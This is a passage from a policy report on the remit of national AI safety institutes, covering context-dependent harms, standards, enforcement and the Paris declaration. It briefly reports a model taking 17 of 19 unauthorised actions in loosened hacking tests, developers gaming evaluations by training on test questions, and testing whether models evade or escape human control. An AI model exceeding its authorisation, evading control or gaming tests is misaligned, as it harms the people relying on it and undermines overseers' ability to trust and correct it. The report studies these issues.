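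Even people who want a narrow agenda find it hard not to add tasks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn the UK institute not to overstretch its technical staff by becoming a research funder or leading the use of AI in public services. But they also want it to help build a British industry of private AI testers, which they acknowledge would require a wider mandate.

### A narrow remit could admit Chinese experts

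LaRivee thought that some members might refuse to discuss policy with China but accept Chinese specialists in a purely technical group. The San Francisco meeting was a partial precedent, since its American hosts expected scientists from governments outside the Network to attend, according to NIST. Adan and colleagues suggested inviting particular institutions, such as the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab, to join projects with a fixed end date, so that any cooperation that went badly would end with the project.

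This could work if the members' objections to China concern policy, such as human rights, more than secrets. But evaluation involves secrets, because testers develop techniques for drawing out a dangerous model's full abilities, and Adan and colleagues list these techniques among the things an institute may not want rivals to have. Chinese experts could more easily join work on terminology, statistics or reporting.

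### Choosing what to test is already a policy choice

A critic can accept all five claims and still object that someone has to decide which risks to test. A team with enough staff for one study this quarter might examine whether a model helps people make pathogens, gives dangerous medical advice, or marks down job applicants with foreign names. The team cannot determine by measurement which of these matters most. The Tony Blair Institute conceded in its case for a technical body that there was "no consensus around which risks are most pressing to address".

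British politicians have argued over this choice. A House of Lords committee said the government had exaggerated threats to human existence and should worry more about nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and child sexual exploitation, according to IT Pro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*. The Tony Blair Institute's paper warned against defining the UK institute's role only by national security. Five months later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), told MPs that the institute's new name reflected its focus on risks "with security implications". The examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. They did not include bias, which the founding paper had planned to evaluate.

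Designing a test also involves value judgements. The Network's guidance gives the example of a hiring tool, where the right way to score it depends on whether the employer cares more about finding every strong candidate or rejecting every weak one. The guidance also warns that automated scoring can lead evaluators to focus on whatever a machine can easily mark. A team might therefore neglect psychological harm that develops slowly, without ever deciding that it matters less.

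Adan and colleagues tried to leave the acceptable level of risk outside the Network's scope because they considered that question "more normative than empirical". Yet they also hoped that members would develop shared expectations about "appropriate safety thresholds". Setting a threshold means deciding how much risk to accept, so the question is hard to exclude even for people who believe it should be excluded.

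Supporters can reply that an institute should publish its priorities. The government would say which harms concern it most, and the institute would turn that into a ranked list of tests, with reasons and a note of what it had left out. Legislators could then question ministers about the list. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) likewise says that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government", accountable to Parliament. National statistics offices also have to choose which goods go into the price index, but they publish the basket, and people who disagree about economic policy still use the inflation figure.

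The institutes have taken a few steps in this direction. The AI Security Institute said it concentrated in its first year on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art. That criterion determines which models to test, but not which harms to look for. The Institute for Advanced Study's *US AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) records that the US institute consulted academics and civil society before the San Francisco meeting. But the session was held under the Chatham House Rule, which bars participants from revealing who said what, so outsiders can't tell who pressed for which priorities.

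Secrecy is less of an obstacle than it may seem. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), the Canadian institute asks evaluators to disclose enough for others to understand and trust a result. According to AISI's summary, it would still let them withhold dangerous details, such as test data on chemical weapons. An institute could, for example, say that it tests whether AI systems help with chemical weapons without publishing the questions.

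A published list would largely answer the complaint that an institute hides its values behind technical language. Someone reading a good test result could see that nobody had checked for discrimination. But the choice of what to include would still not be neutral, and people in countries whose governments had no part in writing the list would have no say in it. Supporters therefore have to give up part of LaRivee's claim. A technical body can stay out of arguments about what to do with its results, provided its government lets it, but setting or revising the list requires a political decision.

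Setting priorities is harder for the Network than for a single institute, because the Network answers to no parliament. In February 2026, its members still listed what evaluators should prioritise as an open question. The French institute advises evaluators to start from the decision a test will inform. That helps an evaluator working for one ministry, but the Network serves ten members with different decisions to make.

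## The case for taking up social effects and use in context

A ranked list of tests shows the public which risks an institute has looked for, but not how much harm its tests miss. Supporters of a wider remit think the tests miss a lot, because harm often depends on who uses a system, what they use it for, and who checks the result.

Safety engineers in other fields routinely assess a system for the conditions in which it will be used. For a self-driving car, they specify the road layout, speed limits and weather it will have to cope with. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety and contrast it with "upstream" work on frontier models, which typically tests whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever product it ends up in. Most of the institutes' testing is upstream, and supporters of a wider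 remit want them to work downstream as well.

### What evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute

One of the fullest versions of this case comes from a British research organisation that studies how data and AI affect people and society. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) gave three reasons why testing a model can't establish that the products built on it are safe:

- **Gaming:** a company can train its model on the test questions, or choose the tests that suit it.
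- **Versions:** small changes to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so an institute may test one version while the public uses another.
- **Setting:** a drug regulator knows roughly who will take a new medicine and why, but someone testing a general-purpose model doesn't know whether it will end up in a search engine or a clinic.

The Ada Lovelace Institute published the research behind this argument two months later in *Under the radar?* (2024). The report examines how people evaluate foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers can build products on. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 16 experts in late 2023 and early 2024. Four of the experts worked for AI developers, four worked for independent evaluators, and most of the other eight were academics.

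Going by the footnotes, 13 of the 16 interviewees said that an evaluation can show that a model is unsafe but can't prove that it is safe. Twelve said that the communities most likely to be affected by a model rarely help to design the tests, and independent evaluators added that their clients had never asked about involving these communities. Six said it was hard to predict from a test result how a model would behave in real use. The interviewees disagreed about whether more research could fix this. Some thought that meaningful tests and thresholds were possible with enough investment, while others doubted it, especially outside a very specific use.

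The literature review also found very few direct tests of overreliance, meaning people's tendency to trust a system more than they should. It found no tests aimed specifically at whether a model could intensify surveillance or censorship. The researchers judged effects on whole systems, such as the economy, difficult or impossible to reproduce in a test.

The study is based on only sixteen interviews, and none of the interviewees is listed as working for a hospital, a school or another organisation that uses AI to serve the public. It is therefore good evidence of what evaluators thought of their own methods in early 2024, but weaker evidence of how much harm those methods miss. The Ada Lovelace Institute called for more fundamental research on evaluation, including methods that depend less on the exact wording of a question, rather than dismissing model testing as a waste of effort. Supporters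 of a narrow agenda want that research too.

### From a test score to a patient

Take the hospital model from the start of the report, which invented a drug or diagnosis in 3% of its summaries. Suppose two hospitals each use it for 1,000 patients. Several things happen between the test and the patient:

1. **A supplier turns the model into a product.** It adds instructions and perhaps trains the model further on medical text, so the error rate may no longer be 3%.
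2. **The hospital feeds in its own notes.** At hospital A they resemble the test notes, and 30 summaries contain an error. At hospital B they are full of local abbreviations, and 60 do.
3. **Doctors read the summaries.** At A they compare each one with the notes and catch 27 of the 30 errors. At B they are rushed and have come to trust the tool, so they catch only 30 of the 60.
4. **Doctors act on what they read.** Three errors remain at A and 30 at B. Some will do no harm, but an invented allergy could keep a patient from getting the right antibiotic.

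Hospital B ends up with ten times as many uncorrected errors as hospital A, although both bought the same model with the same test score. The test measured what it was meant to measure, but to predict the outcome at B, someone would have had to test the product on B's notes and watch B's doctors at work. They would also have needed to know how many mistakes doctors made when they wrote the summaries themselves, because if it was 40 per 1,000, even hospital B has become safer.

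A benefits office may lack the third step. An official who refuses a claim because of a faulty summary may never learn of the mistake, and the claimant may never see the summary.

Something similar happened with an older kind of AI. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool appeared accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it predicted were ones doctors had already spotted.

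The sepsis tool did only one job, so its failure doesn't show how often general-purpose models fail in hospitals. A careful tester could also have noticed the antibiotics problem without visiting a ward. The example therefore supports better test methods as much as it supports testing in context. But the internal validation didn't reveal how poor the tool was, which became clear only with results from real hospitals.

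In *Safety first?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Britain's institute to work with each sector's regulators on ways to test particular products. Britain's institute could begin by studying how tools the government was piloting, such as Redbox, an AI assistant for civil servants, affected the people using them.

Some of this work would be familiar to a technical institute. *Under the radar?* describes a proposed experiment on overreliance in which a recruiter chooses a candidate with a language model's help. Researchers would measure how far the model's scores sway the decision, both when the model is right and when it is wrong. An institute that already runs controlled tests could add human participants to them without becoming a social policy department. Forecasting AI's effects on employment would be much further from its skills.

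### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor had made a more radical argument a year before they discussed the sepsis tool. Their *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) argues that, with a few exceptions, it is meaningless to ask whether AI is safe without specifying a context.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a malicious page. The email might say that a project deadline is close and ask the recipient to open an attachment, as thousands of honest emails do. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model isn't given, so it couldn't refuse to write phishing emails without also refusing to write ordinary ones. Similarly, a model that writes an essay has no information about whether the essay is a pupil's homework.

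They concluded that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. They thought red-teaming was still useful as an early warning of what attackers could now do, but not as a test of whether criminals can misuse a model, because "the answer is always yes".

This argument is narrower than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, and said their reasoning applied less strongly to bias and accidents. They accepted that some content, such as child sexual abuse material, is harmful whatever the context, and that models should refuse to produce it. They also thought it made sense to study the model itself when people rely on it for medical or legal advice that may be flawed. The argument from the two hospitals therefore supports having institutes work in hospitals better than the one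 from phishing does.

Cullen O'Keefe's *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) replied that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the product or the place of use, so blanket statements either way don't help. That seems right, and it matters more now that models act as agents. The setting clearly mattered in the British institute's hacking tests in July 2026, because staff had loosened the usual restrictions. But one of the two models took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, which suggests that the model mattered too.

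In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new non-profit research organisation called STABL, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad set of defences that would give institutes work on both models and society's resilience. Alignment, meaning making models behave as intended, is only one part of these defences. They argue that resilience, or society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected part. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, which would limit how much anyone can achieve by controlling the models alone.

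STABL plans to measure specific benefits and harms and to study disruption in labour markets. It will also frequently test whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, so Kapoor and colleagues evidently don't regard research on social effects as a substitute for testing capabilities. They also don't want to keep AI out of existing institutions. They criticise people who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and they want faster clinical trials so that patients benefit from AI-designed drugs.

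### Bias and the languages that tests leave out

Before ministers dropped bias from the British institute's stated priorities, the UK government wrote in the institute's founding paper that governments needed "technical and sociotechnical expertise". Sociotechnical work covers a technology and the people and organisations around it.

Institutes have neglected bias, but researchers had studied it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's review found that most existing tests of ethics and safety concerned bias and the portrayal of groups in text. But the tests were often crude. One study in the review found that a language model could be biased against people because of their dialect, which a test for openly racist statements might miss. An employer that used such a model to screen applicants could reject people because of how they write, even if the model had passed its bias test.

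Testing a real hiring product for bias would require applicants' writing, the decisions about them, and personal details such as ethnicity. Data protection law restricts the use of such details, and some interviewees found that this made bias hard to evaluate. An institute without legal powers has the same difficulty, so it would need help from the employer or a regulator.

Language raises a similar problem of coverage. Most research on evaluation is in English, and the review linked this to a greater risk of biased or unsafe behaviour in languages that are rare in the training data. It cited tests from 2023 in which language models made more mistakes in languages other than English, especially the rarer ones. Models have improved greatly since then, and the Network has run its own multilingual tests, but a translated test can still miss cultural differences. One interviewee pointed out that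 tests developed in the United States may not capture what counts as bias or sensitive content in another culture. Local experts would have to write some of the questions, and preferably choose some of the topics.

### India's alternative

A government that imports most of its frontier AI has little influence over how companies build the models but much more over how clinics, schools and farm advisers use them. It therefore has good reason to want research on that use.

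Rudra Chaudhuri, then director of the think tank Carnegie India, drew on this idea before India had an institute. His *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (2024) offered "loose thoughts" based on conversations with people in industry, government and civil society. Some hoped that an institute on India's own terms would give the government expertise it lacked and give poorer countries more influence over global norms. Others expected another bureaucracy and asked whether India was considering an institute only because the West wanted it to. According to Chaudhuri, much of the scepticism came from seeing the existing institutes as rule-making bodies, which most of them were not.

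Chaudhuri proposed a hub at a leading technology university or at an incubator for socially useful projects. Technologists from Kenya and Nauru would work there with colleagues from Germany and the United States on agriculture, water and health. They would get cheap computing power and adapt openly available language models using data from India and similar countries. Ministries would handle regulation, and the hub wouldn't need to be called an institute.

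Access was central to the proposal. India had recently chaired the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an alliance of 29 countries whose 2023 declaration called for "equitable access to resources". People involved in the negotiations told Chaudhuri that access to computing power was at least as important as safety and risk.

The hub's staff would learn a lot about how farmers and nurses use AI. But the essay doesn't explain who would test what they built, and people who have spent a year developing a crop adviser aren't the best judges of whether it works. In December 2025 Chaudhuri cited a service that already gives 16 million Indian farmers AI-based crop advice in 19 or 20 languages, according to LatestLY's *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* (2025). If 1% of them got badly wrong advice, that would be 160,000 farmers, and an English-language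 test of the underlying model would not identify them.

The institute that India announced in 2025 resembles Chaudhuri's hub in its links with universities, but it is a safety body within a larger programme. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* had predicted that it would come under the "Safe and Trusted AI" pillar of the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that also pays for computing power. This arrangement gives the testers a route to people building Indian products, though both groups depend on a programme meant to help those products succeed.

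India brought the same priorities to the AI Impact Summit, which it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley, and the organisers grouped its aims under "people, planet and progress". Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes, and the others included skills, social inclusion, science and wider access to AI resources.

An AI safety institute can help to test a crop adviser in Marathi, a health chatbot in Swahili, or a maths tutor that gives correct answers but may leave pupils unable to solve the next problem alone. In its mission statement, the Network already promises to share technical tools with countries at all levels of development. The institutes can't supply a country with cheap computing power or train its workforce, but much of what India wants from safety work would require them to change what they test more than what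 kind of body they are.

### Could sector regulators do this instead?

Supporters of a narrow remit can accept that context matters and still argue that other agencies should deal with it. Araujo and colleagues argued that sector regulators, such as a medicines regulator that knows hospitals or a financial regulator that knows banks, would handle the effects of AI in their own sectors better than a single AI body could. In their view, the most advanced models needed a dedicated body because they change quickly and governments had much to catch up on. Making those models safe would also help with every later use.

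This division makes practical sense. Hundreds of products may depend on the same model, so a flaw in it can cause failures in all of them. One institute can look for that flaw once and warn everyone, but it can't visit every hospital, school and benefits office.

The division works only if the sector regulators can do their part. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (2023) argues that Britain's reliance on existing regulators could produce rules suited to each context, but raises concerns about the central government's growing emphasis on promoting innovation. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) also wanted to build on existing bodies and laws, including data protection and equality law, but said that regulators would need new powers, resources and a basis in statute to turn them into a coherent system. Such a system would be expensive. In *Safety first?*, the institute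 estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run.

Some uses of AI have no obvious regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) gives benefits administration and tax fraud detection as examples of government work that regulators often don't directly oversee. It also found that oversight of recruitment was patchy. A wrong decision in these areas can cost someone their income, and that person may have no way of knowing that AI was involved.

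The problem persisted in 2026. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reported limited evidence that current methods of checking AI in the British public sector are effective. Many relied on self-assessment. The research also found that effects on society were hard to measure, so the task would still be difficult for an AI safety institute.

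Weak regulators are a reason for institutes to help, but not necessarily to take over. An interviewee in *Under the radar?* thought model evaluations were most useful for showing organisations that deploy AI which properties to test for themselves. An institute could do this for the hospitals by warning that a model invents diagnoses when notes contain unfamiliar abbreviations. The medicines regulator or the hospital would then test for this problem with the hospital's own notes and doctors.

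In the benefits office, there may be nobody to receive the warning. The British institute could test the department's system if ministers asked it to, but it would be one part of government examining another, with no right of entry and no power to stop a faulty system. At a minimum, it would need advance permission to publish its findings. A country with few specialised regulators would face the same gap in many more sectors, and a small institute there would have to choose between them. It might reasonably test crop advice for millions of farmers before testing again whether a model can help with a cyber attack, particularly if a larger institute abroad has already run that test and will share the result.

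## The case for tying tests to standards and rules

If an institute found that a benefits office's AI was wrongly refusing claims, it could publish a warning, but nobody would have to fix the system. Supporters of standards and rules see the same problem with tests of the most capable models. In their view, a test protects people only if someone has to act when the result is bad enough, for example by delaying a release, adding a safeguard or paying for the damage.

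Most institutes can supply the test and advise on which results should count as acceptable, but the duty to act on those results, and an authority to enforce it, must come from elsewhere.

### From a hacked network to a decision

On 1 December 2026 the UK institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026). Zero Energy, a simulated company network, is the hardest hacking test the institute has built. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attack cost $168 in model usage. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards and nobody was defending the network, so the result shows the models' capabilities rather than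 what an ordinary customer could do with them.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The institute said its results supported OpenAI's view that both models qualify as Critical.

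But the most important decision, whether to release the model, was OpenAI's. According to Constantin, the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the model's public release. OpenAI launched it, with the Critical rating, about two weeks before the institute published its report. The institute may well have told the company its findings before the launch. Even so, the framework, which OpenAI describes as a guide for spotting new capabilities and planning how to respond, is a company policy that OpenAI can rewrite.

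Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded on the day of the report with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It told organisations to take systems off the internet unless they need to be there and to patch the rest within hours, according to *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* by the IT firm KBY Technologies. The agency expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027. Once people have downloaded such a model, no developer can restore safeguards that users have removed.

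Supporters of a narrow technical agenda can fairly count this as a success. The institute found something important, and an agency with the right expertise turned it into practical advice within hours. But the advice leaves the work to thousands of organisations that had no part in building the model, and many of them won't do it.

### Who could have required more

Almost nobody in Britain could have required OpenAI to do anything. The institute is a research organisation within its ministry, according to the page for its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026). Two weeks before the result, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had listed ten gaps in British arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers to get access to models, mandatory incident reporting, and a power to stop a dangerous system. The committee is also running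 a longer inquiry, in which it will compare the protections in the proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with the evidence it hears, including on how companies test their models and report incidents (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

Under regulations from 2018, British regulators can order operators of essential services, such as water and electricity companies, to improve their security. A water company might therefore have to defend itself against attacks involving GPT-6.2 Astra, but no regulator has a comparable power over the company that built the model.

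The American framework for covered frontier models targets this kind of capability, but it is voluntary. State laws aside, federal officials alarmed by a model would have to persuade OpenAI to hold it back.

The EU is the exception, because its AI Office could investigate the model and the European Commission could ultimately restrict it. A British report wouldn't oblige the office to act, but it would be a good reason to start asking questions.

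### How Europe connects a test to a duty

The AI Act requires developers to evaluate powerful models and reduce serious risks, but the details of how to do this are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

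For a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, the code's chapter on safety and security works roughly like this:

1. **The company draws its lines in advance.** It writes a safety framework that sorts risks into tiers, mostly according to what a model can do, and explains which level of risk it would accept.
2. **It evaluates the model.** The code names four risks that every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyber attacks, and harmful manipulation. The company normally has to bring in qualified outside evaluators as well.
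3. **It compares the results with its lines.** It leaves a margin for error. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it has to reduce the risk before going ahead, and it may have to restrict or withdraw a model that is already on sale.
4. **It reports to the AI Office.** The report contains the results and the company's reasons for thinking the model safe enough, and is generally due by the time of release.
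5. **It reports serious incidents.** The first report is due within two days if the model was involved in a severe disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cyber security breach.

Under the code, a test result can decide whether a company may sell its model. The weak point is the first step, where each company proposes its own tiers. Two companies could therefore get the same result on Zero Energy and reach different conclusions about whether to release. The AI Office can dispute a company's reasoning, but it has no common threshold to cite.

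European standards bodies are supposed to supply more of the detail over time. Once the EU has formally adopted a standard for these duties, a company that meets it will be legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. Whoever writes the standard will therefore greatly influence what the law means in practice.

### Fort's three ways to write standards

Before the Network first met, Kristina Fort examined who could write such standards internationally. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) argued that institutes were well placed to help because they combine technical expertise with the standing of a government body. They could also speak for the public in a process that industry usually leads.

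In the hacking case, a measurement standard would specify how well protected the simulated network must be and how many runs to do. A performance standard would set the success rate that counts as too high, and a process standard would describe what the developer does next. Fort proposed three groups that could write these standards and judged each by how quickly it could respond to new technology, how widely others would accept its work, and how much expertise it had.

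| Who writes the standards | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes of the governments that signed in Seoul | High | Low | High | Test methods, safety thresholds, risk management |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Processes that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents |
| The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two global standards organisations | Low | High | Low | Shared terms, and specifications that let systems work together |

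The Seoul signatories are mostly rich American allies with similar views on rights and safety. Fort expected them to agree on standards fairly quickly, revise them often and draw directly on the institutes' research. Other countries might copy the standards, especially if the signatories made them binding at home. But China and others might reject standards they had no part in writing, and established standards organisations might resent the competition. Most of the institutes, including the British one, would also need a wider mandate and more staff.

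Fort's rating of "high" for responsiveness now looks generous, because the Network, whose membership overlaps heavily with the Seoul group's, was slow to produce its first joint guidance. That guidance sets no thresholds.

A US–China group would include the two countries that matter most for frontier AI. Both have plenty of technical experts and people who know how standards bodies work. The obstacles are mainly political. Fort thought the biggest was probably American suspicion of Chinese influence on standards. Fort also thought China might not want to join a group made up mostly of American allies, in which case the two countries could meet alone. The talks would probably be private and leave out most companies, civil society groups and poorer countries.

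The two governments could start with a plan for what each would do if a model got out of its developer's control, including whom to call and what to tell them. This seems more achievable than agreeing on a shared threshold for acceptable risk, and it would be useful even if they never agreed on one.

**The ISO/IEC committee** already has procedures for setting standards and a broad membership. In August 2024 it had 39 participating members, including Brazil and India, and had published 31 AI standards. Each country has one seat, which usually belongs to its national standards body, so an institute would have to advise that body or get one of its own experts nominated to a working group. Either route would help fix the committee's lack of deep AI expertise and make it less dependent on industry.

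The committee is slow, however. ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years, and they sell most of their standards. The UK institute spent five months building Zero Energy, and the models solved it on their first attempt. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". An international standard that specified a particular test could be useless before the committee finished voting on it.

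Fort didn't want governments to choose only one group, and suggested that the Seoul group could later submit its standards to ISO and IEC. That order makes sense because institutes can keep changing the tests while the global committee adopts the parts that have stopped changing, such as definitions and reporting formats. Lawmakers should likewise attach a duty to a capability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help, and let a technical body update the test for that capability.

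In *Safer together* (2024), the non-profit The Future Society went beyond common standards and suggested that the Network's members could recognise each other's evaluations. Mutual recognition is easy while evaluations are only advice, but if the AI Office relied on a British result to restrict a product, it would have to defend in court a test it hadn't run. The Future Society also warned against depending too heavily on a partner in critical areas, since political changes could end the cooperation.

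### What governments and companies signed in Paris

The most recent attempt to connect evaluation, accountability and incident reporting across borders is a declaration of 9 November 2026, the result of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch government as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The Dutch version lists these signatories:

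- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs

The list of signatories differs between versions. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK, for a total of six governments, and adds Sakana AI, for a total of ten companies. It also lists four civil society signatories, including LawZero, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation. The declaration was still open to new endorsements, which probably explains why the other version has three more governments, but not why it lacks Sakana AI.

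The signatories committed to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. The framework is meant to focus on dangerous misuse, such as cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction, and on models that escape human control. The signatories also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols and stress test results.

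The declaration gives the Network a modest role. The signatories recognise that existing networks, including NAAIMES, can help in "making evaluation methods and results more comparable and accessible" to countries in different regions. They didn't ask the Network to set thresholds, judge models or check whether anyone keeps the promises.

On accountability, the signatories promised credible independent evaluation and strict compliance with safety standards that competent national authorities set or recognise. The governments accepted that laws need to make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Developers agreed to disclose what their models can do and their known limitations and risks. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of room to refuse.

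Developers also promised shutdown mechanisms that must work during training and internal use as well as after release. The commitment covers only operations within the developer's control, so it excludes copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. For those copies, developers only acknowledged the danger of people removing the safeguards.

**Incident reporting** is the least developed part. The signatories want rapid alert systems and a shared way to classify incidents, and see value in promptly sharing information about serious cyber incidents and failures of control. But they agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. Governments promised more firmly to give whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

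*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. Of the Network's ten members, only Britain, France, Canada and Japan are on the Dutch list, so the Network's new role comes from a text that most of its members haven't signed.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared limits on risk. The complaint is fair, but it matters more in some countries than in others. In France, Finland and the Netherlands, a promise of strict compliance with recognised standards can build on the AI Act. Britain has no authority responsible for setting binding safety standards for frontier models, so the same promise adds very little there until Parliament creates one.

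The hacking test shows the limits of the declaration. The British institute began testing GPT-6.2 Astra the day after OpenAI signed. OpenAI gave access, independent evaluators tested the model, and the institute published its findings. These steps were consistent with the declaration, and they had also happened with earlier models. The declaration does not cover what OpenAI should do once the evaluators agree that its model is Critical.

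### Would enforcement cost an institute its access?

One objection to legal consequences is that they could damage the cooperation that testing depends on. The British institute, for example, got an unreleased model with the safeguards off in time to test it before launch. A company that expected a bad result to lead to a fine might provide only what the law required, and only through its lawyers. A law can require access to a model, but it is much harder to make a company's engineers volunteer the weaknesses they know about, such as a safeguard that fails on requests in Welsh.

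Supporters of tying tests to rules reply that an institute can lose voluntary access anyway, as the British one did for 17 days in September. Voluntary testing is also unfair to the companies that cooperate. So far the institute has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other developers' models. A rival that withheld an equally capable model from the institute would have avoided the headlines.

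The two sides are partly talking about different powers, since a government can require developers to submit their most capable models for testing without letting the testers punish anyone for the results. The law might require at least two weeks of access before release, and companies could still offer more. This would guarantee the institute some access while preserving some of the goodwill it has now.

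Such a law would help a company whose home government informally asks it to keep a model from foreign testers, because the company could say that the law requires it to share the model. A British institute would still be exposed to American pressure. If Washington turned the request into an order, the company would face two conflicting laws and would probably obey the American one, or postpone its British launch. The reply is therefore the stronger argument about access, but the objection is stronger about candour, which is mainly a reason to be careful about who enforces the law.

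### One body or two?

The EU has put testing and enforcement in the same office, so the people who saw the model misbehave can demand the relevant documents without first explaining the problem to another agency. Experts in frontier AI are also scarce, and a small country may struggle to staff even one good team. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), Alex Sobel, chair of Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for a single AI regulator that would set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. Sobel mainly wanted one regulator for all of AI, which a government could create with or without moving the testers into it.

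A combined body has awkward incentives, though. If it lets a model onto the market and later finds a serious flaw, it has to admit its own mistake. It also has a reason to hold back uncertain findings. The British institute reported that a setup error had given the models more access to Zero Energy than intended, and that the results don't show whether they could avoid detection in a live network. In an enforcement case, OpenAI's lawyers would use both admissions to challenge the findings. An enforcer might respond by running better tests, but it might also publish less.

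Having a separate tester and regulator avoids some of this, provided that the regulator exists and considers the tester's findings. South Korea has both, but its fines are too small to give the regulator much force. Britain has a strong tester but no regulator to receive its reports.

American transport safety offers a useful model for linking tests to rules, because the investigators are independent but the regulator can't simply ignore them. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and recommends changes, but it can't order an airline to do anything. By law, the transportation secretary must answer each recommendation addressed to the department in writing within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting it.

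Britain could copy this without turning its institute into a regulator. If the institute found that a model had crossed a serious threshold, a regulator with the power to delay or restrict the release would have to act or explain publicly why not. Companies would lose some of their reasons to be frank. But the institute could keep publishing tentative findings, because a finding would start an inquiry rather than settle a case.

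Ninety days would be far too long for frontier models. The institute finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, and the model was on sale within days.

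## The case for leaving wider questions to other international forums

Parliament could create a regulator to act on the British institute's findings. But ministers want to agree safeguards with other countries before they introduce a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). They hope to agree these safeguards through the G20, a group of the world's largest economies.

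Supporters of other forums would settle the institutes' priorities in a similar way, by leaving wider questions to bodies with more members. This works only if those bodies take them up.

### Why one report can't be both fast and widely accepted

The most detailed plan of this kind was about scientific reports. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on how countries could reach a shared understanding of AI's risks. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, concluded that no single institution could manage it. They proposed two reports:

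- **A UN report** on a broad range of AI's risks and benefits, which scientists and governments would write together over several years.
- **An independent report** on the risks of the most advanced systems, at least once a year. Academics would control the text, and governments might do no more than endorse the list of questions.

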